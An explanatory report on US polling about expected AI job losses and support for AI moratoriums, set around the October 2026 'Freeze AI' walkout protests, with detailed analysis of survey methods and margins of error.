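# US public opinion on AI job loss and AI moratoriums around the October 2026 protests

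## The October 20 protests and the polls quoted in the coverage

Pollsters ask Americans both what they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do, such as whether it will leave fewer jobs, and what they want the government to do about it, such as whether it should halt work on more advanced systems. Supporters call such a halt a pause, a freeze or a moratorium. On Tuesday, October 20, 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, activists and students in about 50 US cities and campuses held a national day of protest to demand a freeze on AI development. News coverage reported their demand alongside figures on public worry about AI, including the finding that 71% of Americans expect it to mean fewer jobs.

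People who expect AI to destroy jobs may not want a freeze. They may prefer retraining or higher taxes on AI companies, or think that nothing can stop it. Some supporters of a freeze may also care more about electricity bills or human extinction than about jobs. A poll on jobs therefore cannot by itself show how many people agree with the protesters.

### The walkout

The nonprofit Irreplaceable organised the protests. It launched in August 2026 and wants federal legislation on AI. Several climate activists founded the group with leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, according to *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED.

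Irreplaceable's event page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, listed 18 partner organisations on October 14 and 22 on October 16. Many of them work mainly on other causes. These include the climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March, the union National Nurses United and the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. At least one partner, Stop the AI Race, exists to oppose AI development.

By October 16 Irreplaceable had also listed 22 walkout sites in 12 states and Washington, DC. All but three were universities, and every entry was still marked "Details coming soon". On October 20 KQED put the number of cities and campuses at 50, including Los Angeles and New York. The crowds that local reporters described were small. About two dozen people stood outside the San Francisco office of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. News 12 Westchester reported in *Students across New York join nationwide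 ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) that dozens of students walked out at the State University of New York's Purchase campus. Students at Fordham University also took part.

The Boston protest had looked likely to be one of the larger ones. *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reported that organisers expected students from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Boston University, Wellesley, UMass and Tufts, as well as professors and workers. *Ralliers demand frontier AI freeze at Beacon Hill rally* (Daily Hampshire Gazette, 2026) reported dozens of people on the State House steps. Matt Bach, president of the state's largest teachers' union, spoke there against AI investors' interest in schools.

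About two dozen protesters had also turned out in San Francisco a month earlier, on September 17, outside the Dreamforce technology conference, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). The October walkout spread the protest to many more places, but in San Francisco, at least, it did not draw a visibly bigger crowd.

Turnout is a poor gauge of public opinion. The Boston rally ran from 1 to 3 p.m. on a Tuesday, when most people with jobs are at work, and a person who would tell a pollster that AI should slow down may never consider marching for it, so the small crowds do not refute polls that find wide support for a pause. A few committed people can also put a city on the list, so the number of cities does not confirm those polls.

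### What "freeze" meant

Irreplaceable's demand was "Freeze AI Now". Its event page added that the people should determine the future of AI instead of "big tech CEOs". Irreplaceable modeled the demand on the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. It recalled the million people who filled Central Park on June 12, 1982, and credited the movement with moving both governments back from the brink. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026), an essay in The Nation, had drawn lessons about AI from the same movement a few weeks before.

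The slogan doesn't specify which systems would stop or what would end the freeze, and local organisers and reporters filled in these details differently. An invitation to an MIT workshop on October 13, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), called for help organising a walkout for a pause that would last until there was a plan for "safety, public oversight, and shared benefits". Boston 25 News described a call for a national freeze on AI development and more public participation in decisions about it. The pause described in the Daily Hampshire Gazette would apply to "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models, and not to ordinary AI products. KQED reported a demand for a pause so that the public and Congress could set guardrails. News 12 Westchester reported that students also asked for stronger regulation, which does not require a halt.

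Irreplaceable's longer-term programme is milder than its slogan. The group sums up the programme as "a say, a stake, and a slowdown", and its home page defines the slowdown as preventing the development of AI systems that pose existential risks, a much narrower category than AI as a whole. The timetable is also slow for a group that wants a freeze now. *Our Plan* schedules recruitment for 2026, coalition-building for 2027 and pressure on candidates for 2028, and aims for binding federal rules by January 1, 2030.

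People who want safety tests before new models come out, people who want the leading companies to stop for six months, and people who want no more AI of any kind could all have joined the walkout in good conscience. But they would answer most survey questions about a pause differently.

Job loss was one of several grievances. On its event page, Irreplaceable accused AI companies of destroying jobs, stealing people's work, wrecking the climate and spying on communities. It also quoted warnings from inside the industry, including one from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. One sign outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". At Purchase, a senior studying mathematics and computer science worried about AI replacing coding and other entry-level jobs, while another was more troubled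 that fellow students could no longer write a basic essay.

### The poll figures in the coverage

The 71% figure matches a result in McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which draws on a survey of US adults that the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, ran on June 22–28, 2026. The survey took place almost four months before the walkout and before Irreplaceable became public, so it cannot reflect any effect of the protests or of the September warnings from AI company staff that the organisers quoted.

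Two days after the walkout, International Business Times' *2 in 3 Americans Disapprove of How Trump is Handling AI* (2026) reported a different poll, in which more than six in ten respondents saw a high or very high risk that AI will make many jobs useless. The headline made a stronger claim, that most Americans believe AI "Will Likely Eliminate Many Jobs". People call a risk high when the outcome would be bad enough, even if they think it less likely than not, so a question about risk will not always give the same share as a question about what will probably happen. The headline also reported that two in three Americans disapprove of President Trump's handling of AI, which may reflect party loyalty as much as any view of the technology.

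Some local outlets covered the walkout without citing any poll. News 12 Westchester relied on interviews with students. Boston 25 News ran an Associated Press file photograph labelled "AP Poll AI" above its preview but gave no figure. *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026), from the radio station WHYN, also gave none. *‘It’s a black box’* (Adame, 2026), a preview for the Boston public broadcaster GBH, described the event as an effort to raise awareness of the risks to people's lives and jobs.

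Both pollsters' figures, the 71% and the "six in ten," come from questions about jobs and don't measure how many people want AI development to stop.

### Three proposals that share the name "moratorium"

Polls on an "AI moratorium" seem to contradict each other, partly because Americans have used the phrase for three separate proposals.

The protesters wanted a moratorium on AI development, meaning a halt to building more advanced systems. This use of the word became prominent in March 2023, when more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to work on more powerful AI (Kahn, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, 2023). The current proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would permanently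 ban AI that exceeds human abilities and temporarily pause the most advanced AI development (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

A data centre moratorium would stop construction of the large computing sites that AI companies use to train and run their models. Sanders has also pushed for this, Shapero reported in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. A House bill, H.R. 9442, would pause new and expanded AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards on utility bills, the environment and local consent. A moratorium would affect AI itself only indirectly, because companies could keep developing models on their existing computers or build elsewhere. A resident who wants no data centre nearby, a common position in 2026, may have no opinion on whether AI research should continue.

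Supporters often present the data centre bill and the superintelligence bill together. Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, an open letter of October 26, asks members of Congress to back both and says that "Voters across the spectrum support a pause", without specifying which pause.

The state-law moratorium would halt regulation rather than AI development, which would probably face fewer restrictions as a result. In 2025 Congress considered a provision in the "One Big Beautiful" budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Critics saw it as a gift to large technology companies, and Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025) describes one of the petition drives against it. The Senate removed the provision that July. Another petition, Demand Progress' *Block Trump's AI safety ban*, concerns an executive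 order against states that enforce AI safety rules and the continuing push in Congress to override state laws.

Public Citizen was a partner in the walkout to freeze AI. In its own petition, *Don’t let Congress block AI regulations*, it opposed legislation that would "freeze the enforcement" of state and local safeguards and told Congress that this was no time for "a moratorium on AI policymaking". It also joined two other groups in gathering more than 25,000 signatures against what MacKenzie, in *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption*, calls an "AI law moratorium". Public Citizen wants more control over AI in each case, but a reader who saw only the words "freeze" and "moratorium" could easily think its positions contradict each other.

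Polls from 2025 are open to the same misreading. In May, Echelon Insights, working with Common Sense Media, found that nearly three in five likely voters opposed a moratorium on state-level AI regulation, including half of Republicans. In November, a YouGov poll with the Institute for Family Studies found 57% against and 19% in favour of using a military spending bill to block state AI rules. Both results appear in *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, a polling memo from the same advocacy group, Public Citizen. Most of these respondents wanted to keep rules on AI, so citing the results as evidence that Americans reject the protesters' kind of moratorium would reverse their meaning. The memo also includes an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. A person could consistently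 support both that pause and state AI rules.

### How to read a poll

Most news reports understate how much it matters how a pollster finds respondents. A probability panel is a standing group recruited by random sampling, for example from a list of home addresses, so that nearly everyone in the population has some chance of being invited. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered for online surveys. The pollster weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population in age, sex, education and other known traits. Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, which is a particular concern for questions about AI because people who regularly fill in online surveys may be more at ease with technology than people who do not.

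A poll's margin of error accounts only for chance in who gets sampled. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin for a simple random sample is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. For a result of 71% with 1,000 respondents, that is about 2.8 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 100 people, such as the youngest adults, it is nearly 9 points. Weighting usually widens the margin further. The formula assumes random selection, so it is at best a rough guide for an opt-in sample. With either kind of sample, the margin doesn't account for leading questions or for possible differences in opinion between people who agree to take part and those who refuse.

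The population a poll covers also matters. Some polls cover all adults, some registered voters, and some likely voters, those the pollster expects to vote. Likely voters tend to be older than adults in general, and the group excludes non-citizens, who may also lose work to AI. Summaries often don't distinguish between these populations. In Public Citizen's memo, for example, the heading "Two Thirds of Americans Want AI Regulation" appears above a result for registered voters.

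The memo is a reminder to also check who paid for a poll. Common Sense Media helped run the campaign against the state-law moratorium in June 2025, a month after its poll on the subject. The Future of Life Institute, whose poll found 64% support for an immediate pause, had called for one in its 2023 letter. A sponsor with a cause may hire a competent polling firm, and its results are not necessarily false, but it usually has a say in the questions and can choose which answers to publish. The best check is to read the exact question and then look for a similar one from a pollster with no stake in the policy.

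## The Pew survey behind the 71% figure

The 71% comes from one multiple-choice question that Pew asked 3,488 US adults in June 2026. The question began "Thinking about the U.S. over the next 20 years" and continued "do you think that artificial intelligence (AI) will lead to...". The four answer options were more jobs, fewer jobs, will not make much difference, and not sure. Pew had asked the same question in August 2024. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a topline (a list of questions and totals), gives both sets of results.

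| Answer | August 12–18, 2024 | June 22–28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 64% | 71% |
| Will not make much difference | 14% | 10% |
| More jobs | 5% | 5% |
| Not sure | 16% | 14% |
| No answer | under 0.5% | 1% |

The wording is fairly neutral. Pew rotated the first two options, "more jobs" and "fewer jobs", which guards against people picking whatever comes first. It also let people say they were not sure, so fewer of the 71% were guessing than if everyone had to choose. Among the 86% who gave one of the other three answers, about 83% expected fewer jobs, up from 77% in 2024.

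The order of the questions may have biased the answers. In the topline, the job question comes after one about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned, and after at least one other question that Pew has not yet released. Thinking about their concerns first may have made some respondents more pessimistic about jobs, though probably not many.

The share expecting more jobs did not change between 2024 and 2026. The share expecting fewer jobs rose as the share expecting AI to make little difference fell 4 points and the share who were unsure fell 2 points, with rounding accounting for the rest of the increase. These are net changes, so some individuals may have moved in the opposite direction.

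### Who answered

Pew's American Trends Panel is a probability panel. Since 2018 Pew has recruited its members by post, from a random sample of addresses on a US Postal Service list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. In each household it invites the adult with the next birthday. The research firm SSRS ran the June survey in English and Spanish and interviewed 3,362 people online and 126 by telephone. Each respondent received $5 to $20, with more going to people from harder-to-reach groups. These details come from Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026).

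SSRS approached 4,069 panel members, and 86% of them completed the survey. That rate sounds excellent, but it counts only people who had already agreed to answer Pew's surveys. Only 12% of the people Pew originally contacted responded to a recruitment survey. Of the respondents whom Pew then invited to join the panel, 74% agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active in June 2026. Multiplying the four stages gives the cumulative response rate:

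0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.86 ≈ 0.03

About 3% of the people Pew first tried to reach ended up in the results. A low response rate biases a poll only if the people who are missing would have answered differently from otherwise similar people who took part.

Pew tries to limit this bias by weighting the sample to match the population on age, sex, education, race, region, religion, party and 2024 vote, among other traits. It also adjusts for whether people volunteer and how often they use the internet, which should keep people comfortable with technology from being overrepresented. Pew's list doesn't include occupation or AI use. If software developers were more willing than truck drivers to join the panel, for example, weighting by education would correct only part of the imbalance.

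At the last of the four stages, SSRS approached 581 panel members whose answers do not appear in the results. Even if none of them would have said "fewer jobs", the share would fall from 71% to about 61% (ignoring weights), which is still a clear majority. The same calculation can't help with the recruitment stage, because most of the people Pew contacted never replied.

### Whether the rise since 2024 is more than chance

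Pew gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for the June survey. Sampling error could easily have moved the 71% figure to 70% or 72%, but would rarely have moved it to 67%.

Comparing two surveys requires a wider margin, since chance affects both of them. The 2024 result might have been a little too low and the 2026 result a little too high. Both errors are unlikely to be near their maximum at once, so statisticians do not simply add the two margins. They square each one, add the squares and take the square root:

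margin for the change = √(m₁² + m₂²)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the margins of the two surveys. Pew's topline gives no margin for 2024. If that survey was exactly as precise as the one in 2026, the margin for the change is

√(1.8² + 1.8²) = √6.48 ≈ 2.5 points

The observed rise was 7 points, nearly three times as large. Before rounding, the difference could have been anywhere from 6 to 8 points, and even 6 is well above 2.5.

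The conclusion hardly depends on the margin of error assumed for the 2024 survey. A 7-point rise would fall within the margin for the change only if the 2024 survey's own margin were at least √(7² − 1.8²), or about 6.8 points. A simple random sample of about 200 people would have that margin, and Pew's national surveys are many times larger. The formula also treats the two samples as separate, but some panel members may have answered both surveys, which would normally make the measured change more reliable.

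A larger sample would have added little precision. The previous wave, which ran from May 26 to June 1, had 9,750 respondents and still had a margin of error of 1.4 points, according to its edition of *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (Pew Research Center, 2026).

The rise is therefore very unlikely to be a sampling accident. It is also hard to attribute to a change of method, because the wording was identical and both surveys came after June 2024, when the panel stopped being entirely online. But two surveys cannot show whether expectations worsened steadily over the two years or jumped in the spring of 2026.

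Americans became more likely to expect job losses after 2024, but their general concern about AI barely changed. In June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 51% in 2024 and 52% in 2023. Concern had jumped earlier, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Age, party and education

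The flat national figure for concern hides large movements among younger and older adults. McClain and Park break down both questions by age.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and older | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

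Adults under 30 changed most on both questions. In 2024 they were less likely than people aged 30 to 64 to expect fewer jobs, but by 2026 the difference had disappeared. The latest figures for the age groups under 65 are effectively the same (73%, 74% and 72%), so they don't show that the young are unusually pessimistic about jobs. The outliers are people aged 65 and older, most of whom have retired.

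Some changes in the table are more reliable than others, since each age group is much smaller than the full sample. The 12-point rise among the youngest adults would be within chance only if the margin of error for that group were about 8.5 points in each survey, equivalent to a random sample of about 130 people. Pew almost certainly interviewed several times that many. The 3-point rise among people aged 50 to 64 could be due to chance. Pew's margin for Republicans, a group of 1,513 respondents, is 2.8 points, and a group of that size in both years would need a change of about 4 points to stand out from chance. The 5-point rise among the oldest adults is near the limit of what chance could produce.

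The two questions also rank the age groups differently. People aged 65 and older are the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI and the least likely to expect fewer jobs. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell by 9 points in two years while the expectation of job loss held steady or rose slightly. If fear for jobs were the main cause of unease about AI, the answers to the two questions would probably follow more similar patterns. Older people who dislike AI must often have other reasons, and a campaign built on job loss may not reach them.

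McClain and Park don't break down the job question by party or education. If another source reports a partisan split from this survey, the same test as before applies, and the gap needs to be almost 4 points before it is worth interpreting. The margins of error are 2.8 points for Republicans and 2.6 for Democrats, with each group including independents who lean towards the party.

### What "fewer jobs" leaves open

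The 71% figure comes from a question about the country, and people often expect worse for the country than for themselves. In a February survey for its report *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. For positive effects, the shares were 16% for society and 23% for themselves. These figures cover all the effects of AI, so they don't measure how many people fear for their own jobs. But the gap is a reason not to read the 71% as meaning that seven in ten workers feel threatened. The survey also covered all adults, including students and retirees, so many of the 71% have no job to lose.

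The answer also doesn't show how large a loss respondents expect. Someone who expects 1% fewer jobs in 2046 and someone who expects half of all jobs to disappear would both choose "fewer jobs". They would presumably disagree about how urgent the problem is, and perhaps about whether it justifies stopping AI development.

Respondents did not say when they expected the losses either. Someone could believe that AI has eliminated almost no jobs so far and will eliminate few in the next five years, but will still leave fewer jobs in the 2040s. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) answered the Pew results with a "reality check", pointing to research that finds job losses from AI are much rarer than people think. That may be a fair comment on the public mood, but low job losses today cannot refute a prediction about the next two decades.

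Even the word "fewer" is somewhat ambiguous. Taken literally, it refers to the total number of jobs after AI has destroyed some and created others. But McClain and Park also describe the result as more Americans thinking AI will take people's jobs, which could happen even if total employment grew. Some respondents probably meant it in this looser sense. The low share choosing "more jobs" suggests that few expect new work to outweigh the losses, but Pew did not ask about job gains and losses separately.

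People can expect AI to reduce jobs without opposing it. In the June survey, 71% of adults expected fewer jobs, but only 52% were more concerned than excited about AI. Even if all of the 52% expected fewer jobs, another 19% of adults expected fewer jobs without being more concerned than excited. That share is higher if some of the concerned adults did not expect job losses. These people may think that less work would be welcome, or that cheaper goods and better medicine would make up for the lost jobs.

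The job question does not mention policy at all, and respondents answered it almost four months before the walkout.

### The United States among 37 countries

Pew published an international comparison, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), on September 17, 2026. It covers more than 50,000 people in 37 countries, surveyed between February and June. The US figure is again 71%, with the same 7-point rise over two years, so it appears to be the June result reported again. September news stories that quote it are not evidence from another poll.

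The United States ranked third for the share of people expecting fewer jobs, behind South Korea and Australia (both 76%), according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). In 34 of the 37 countries, people expecting fewer jobs outnumbered those expecting more. Only the United States has trend data, because Pew had not asked the question elsewhere before.

| Answer | United States | Median of 37 countries |
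|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 71% | 46% |
| Will not make much difference | 10% | 13% |
| More jobs | 5% | 9% |
| Not sure | 14% | 25% |

The median is the middle country's figure when all 37 are in order. Each row has its own middle country, so the second column does not add up to 100%.

Americans were 25 points more likely than people in the median country to expect fewer jobs, but part of that gap comes from "not sure" answers. Excluding those answers, about 83% of Americans expected fewer jobs, compared with about 68% using the medians, a gap of around 15 points. This comparison is rough because the medians come from different countries. Very few people in either column expected AI to create more jobs than it destroys.

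Uncertainty was especially common in poorer countries. In Thailand and the Philippines, more people chose "not sure" than "fewer jobs". TechSpot reported that within many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less-educated people were more often unsure. A low figure for "fewer jobs" in these countries may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with AI more than confidence about work.

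Moira Fagan, one of Lippert's three co-authors, offered a similar explanation in The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). People in wealthier countries are more likely to have read or heard a lot about AI, and people who know more about it are more likely to think it will eliminate jobs. Reading about AI may make people pessimistic, or people who already fear for their work may follow AI news more closely. TechSpot suggested another explanation, that people in rich countries expect AI to take mainly white-collar jobs, which are more common there. Both explanations could be true, and the survey does not show how much each contributes.

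Nigeria was the only country where more people expected an increase in jobs than a decrease, but the result, 27% to 26%, is effectively a tie. The survey averaged about 1,400 people per country, and with a sample that size, a gap of less than about 4 points between the two answers could be due to chance. Nigerians still differ markedly from Americans, who chose "fewer jobs" over "more jobs" by 14 to 1.

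Age differences also vary by country. The News International reported that in Canada, France, Singapore, Sweden, Indonesia, India and Malaysia, adults aged 18 to 34 were more likely than older people to fear that AI would take jobs. But American adults under 30 had been less likely than the middle-aged to fear this, and had only caught up with them by June.

### Other polls that produced 71%

At least three unrelated polls on AI have also produced a 71% figure, so a news story that quotes the number without a pollster or date could be citing any of them.

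Pew's result is most easily confused with that of an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. That poll measured worry, whereas Pew asked for a prediction. The two results point in a similar direction, but because the questions were different, they do not show that views stayed the same from 2025 to 2026.

Two 71% figures come from poll questions that were not about jobs. The Economist/YouGov figure, from May 2026, is about the speed of AI development, and the Gallup figure is about data centres in the respondent's own area.

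## What other polls found about AI and jobs

Pew's 71% is close to what other pollsters found. In four other national surveys in 2026, between 63% and 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But no more than about three in ten workers feared for their own jobs.

### Predictions for the country

The polling firm CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 adults online from October 1 to 26, 2026, a period that overlapped with the walkout, according to Berkowitz's *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (2026). Negative answers exceeded positive ones by 30.4 percentage points on whether AI will create more jobs, but positive answers led by 10 points on whether it will speed up economic growth.

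A net score doesn't show the underlying shares, because 20% against 50% and 35% against 65% both come to −30. The equivalent score in Pew's June survey would be −66 (5% expecting more jobs minus 71% expecting fewer), so CivicScience's respondents look much less pessimistic. The format may explain part of the difference, since CivicScience built its index from statements such as "AI will lead to faster economic growth", and survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

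In a February poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 45% of Americans expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on the economy and 16% a mostly positive one. This seems to conflict with the optimism about growth, but people may expect companies to produce more with fewer workers and still call that bad for the economy. In a May poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 64% thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone.

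A second October poll ended a week before the walkout. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 65% of adults saw a high risk that the growth of AI would eliminate many jobs. The margin of error is 2 points, according to the topline from ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026). "Many jobs" implies a larger loss than Pew's "fewer jobs", but respondents could see a high risk of that loss without predicting it.

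The other polls are older, and their methods vary. For Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers called random landline and cell phone numbers. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey, conducted with Bentley University, of Gallup's own probability panel. CBS News (2026), like The Economist, hired YouGov, which uses opt-in samples. Marist Poll's *AI Use, September 2025* (2025) is more than a year old, but its question is unusual because it offered only two answers.

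| Survey dates | Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1–26, 2026 | CivicScience, from Berkowitz | over 7,300 adults, online | Whether AI will create more jobs | Net −30.4 |
| October 9–13, 2026 | ABC News | 2,545 adults, probability panel | Risk that AI will eliminate many jobs | 65% high risk |
| June 22–28, 2026 | Pew | 3,488 adults, probability panel | Number of jobs over 20 years | 71% fewer, 5% more |
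| May 13–15, 2026 | CBS News | 2,064 adults, opt-in | Number of jobs available | 65% fewer, 18% more, 17% no effect |
| May 4–11, 2026 | Gallup | 3,270 adults, probability panel | Number of jobs over 10 years | 79% fewer, 6% more |
| March 19–23, 2026 | Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults, random phone numbers | Number of job opportunities | 70% fewer, 7% more, 18% little difference |
| February 13–16, 2026 | YouGov | US adults, opt-in | Number of jobs available | 63% fewer, 7% more, 12% no effect |
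| July 17–21, 2025 | Marist Poll | 1,542 adults | Whether AI will eliminate or create more jobs | 67% eliminate more |

Semafor reported Gallup's 6% figure, and *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives the survey's dates and sample size.

### Why the figures differ

Leaving out "not sure" as an answer seems to raise the share of people expecting more jobs much more than the share expecting fewer. In YouGov's February poll, 18% of respondents gave none of the three answers in the table. The May CBS/YouGov poll offered only those three. Between the two polls, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 63% to 65%, while the share expecting more jobs rose from 7% to 18%. Opinion may have moved a little in those three months, but the likeliest explanation is that people without a firm view mostly chose one of the less pessimistic answers when they had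 to choose.

The time period in a poll's question seems to matter less than one might expect. In Pew's survey, 71% predicted fewer jobs over 20 years, while 79% in Gallup's predicted fewer over 10. If people expected losses to build up, the share should be higher for the longer period. Pew's "not sure" option probably explains its lower figure, since the share rises to about 83% when people who chose that answer are excluded. The CBS, Quinnipiac and YouGov questions did not specify a period.

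Leaving out a neutral option can also raise the share of people who expect job losses. Marist asked only whether AI would create more jobs than it eliminates or the reverse, and 67% expected more losses than gains. Three months earlier, in April 2025, Quinnipiac let people answer that AI would not make much difference. In that poll, 24% chose that option and 56% expected a decrease in jobs.

By March 2026 Quinnipiac's 56% had risen to 70%. If the 2025 survey had the same 3.3-point margin of error as the 2026 survey, the margin for the change is about 4.7 points, so the 14-point rise cannot plausibly be chance. About 6 points came from people who had expected more job opportunities and another 6 from people who had expected little difference. Gallup's figure also rose, from 73% in 2025 to 79%, though it had been 75% before 2025. But YouGov's results did not change significantly between September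 2025 and February 2026. If all three are right, most of the change Quinnipiac measured had probably happened by September 2025.

### Fear for one's own job

Quinnipiac asked the same people about jobs in the country and about their own job. Workers were about as likely as other adults to expect fewer job opportunities (71% of white-collar and 73% of blue-collar workers). But only 30% of workers were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, and 48% were not concerned at all. So at least four in ten workers expected fewer opportunities without being very or somewhat concerned about their own job.

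The two beliefs are compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would most workers who thought their own jobs were safe. "Job opportunities" also includes vacancies, which matter most to people looking for work. A nurse with a secure job may reasonably worry about a son's first job search. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, suggested instead that people are more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine losing out in it themselves.

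Part of the 40-point gap in Quinnipiac's results also comes from comparing a prediction with a worry. Asking the same question about society and about the respondent is a cleaner test. In the ABC News poll, 57% of adults called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally, a gap of 8 points. The gap in Pew's February survey was 9 points. Neither poll included this comparison for jobs alone, where the gap may well be wider, though probably still under 40 points.

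Questions about households fall between the two. Konduparty (2026) reported that in a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or another member of their household out of work, 37% did not, and 10% were unsure or did not answer. YouGov's May poll asked about jobs that respondents and their families depend on, and found 25% very worried, 26% somewhat worried, 25% slightly worried and 24% not worried at all. The total share who are worried is 51% or 76%, depending on whether "slightly worried" is counted.

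Household figures are higher partly because a household can contain several jobs. Quinnipiac found that 30% of workers fear for their jobs. If two earners each had a 30% chance of being afraid, independently of each other, at least one would be afraid in 51% of such households (1 − 0.7²). This is close to YouGov's and Reuters/Ipsos's results partly by luck, because couples tend to share worries and many households have one earner or none. But the calculation shows that 53% for households and 30% for workers need not conflict.

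Fear for one's own job is much less common, but it has also grown. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30%, which exceeds the margin of error for the change, about 6 points for workers. Gallup's longer series asks about technology in general. The share of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose from 15% in 2021 to 22% in 2023, according to Marketplace (2023). In September 2026, Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) put it at 27%, up from 20% in 2025.

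Fewer workers think they are likely to lose their job. LatestLY (2026) reported that about 18% told Gallup in February 2026 that technology was likely to eliminate their role within five years, up from 15% in 2025. This share is lower than the share who worry partly because people can worry about something they consider improbable, and partly because a worker may expect the job to last five years but not fifteen.

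Job losses that workers attribute to AI are rarer still, at about 3% of workers in a national poll of 1,250 employed adults reported in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). The same poll found 6% in roles that AI had created and 9% with promotions linked to AI. All three figures cover 2023 to 2026. The poll left out people who had lost a job and not found another, so 3% may be too low.

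Yet in an August survey of young adults by Axios and Generation Lab, which Berkowitz also mentions, more than a quarter had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. The two results can both be true. If 3% of workers have lost a job to AI, a person who knows ten randomly chosen workers has a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of knowing at least one who has. Many people can therefore know someone who lost a job to AI even if few jobs are lost, which may help explain why people are more pessimistic about the country than about themselves.

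People may also worry more about finding a job than about losing one. Brown and Rothschild's *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,062 adults, conducted from September 28 to October 4, that asked how concerned they were that people who want work can't find it. The share who were very concerned had risen sharply. The question did not mention AI, so weak hiring for any reason could have caused the rise.

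People can want workers protected without fearing for their own jobs. In a September survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten adults thought the government should prioritise protecting US workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

### Who is most worried

In Quinnipiac's March survey, the groups most pessimistic about the national job market were often not the ones most worried about their own jobs. The first column of the table covers all adults in each group. The second covers only those who work and combines the "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned" shares.

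| Group | Expect fewer job opportunities | Concerned about own job |
|---|---|---|
| Born 1997–2008 (Gen Z) | 81% | 26% |
| Born 1981–1996 (millennials) | 71% | 34% |
| Born 1965–1980 (Gen X) | 67% | 25% |
| Born 1946–1964 (baby boomers) | 66% | 35% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 72% | 30% |
| $50,000–100,000 | 76% | 32% |
| $100,000–200,000 | 71% | 31% |
| Over $200,000 | 63% | 21% |
| Four-year college degree | 73% | 30% |
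| No four-year degree | 68% | 30% |
| Democrats | 78% | 24% |
| Independents | 73% | 34% |
| Republicans | 61% | 26% |

Most of the differences in the second column could be due to chance. Quinnipiac interviewed 800 workers, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. A group of 200 would have a margin about twice as large, so two such groups would need to differ by about 12 points to make chance an unlikely explanation. Among workers, 39% of women were concerned about their own job, compared with 23% of men. Each of these groups is about half the sample, so a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

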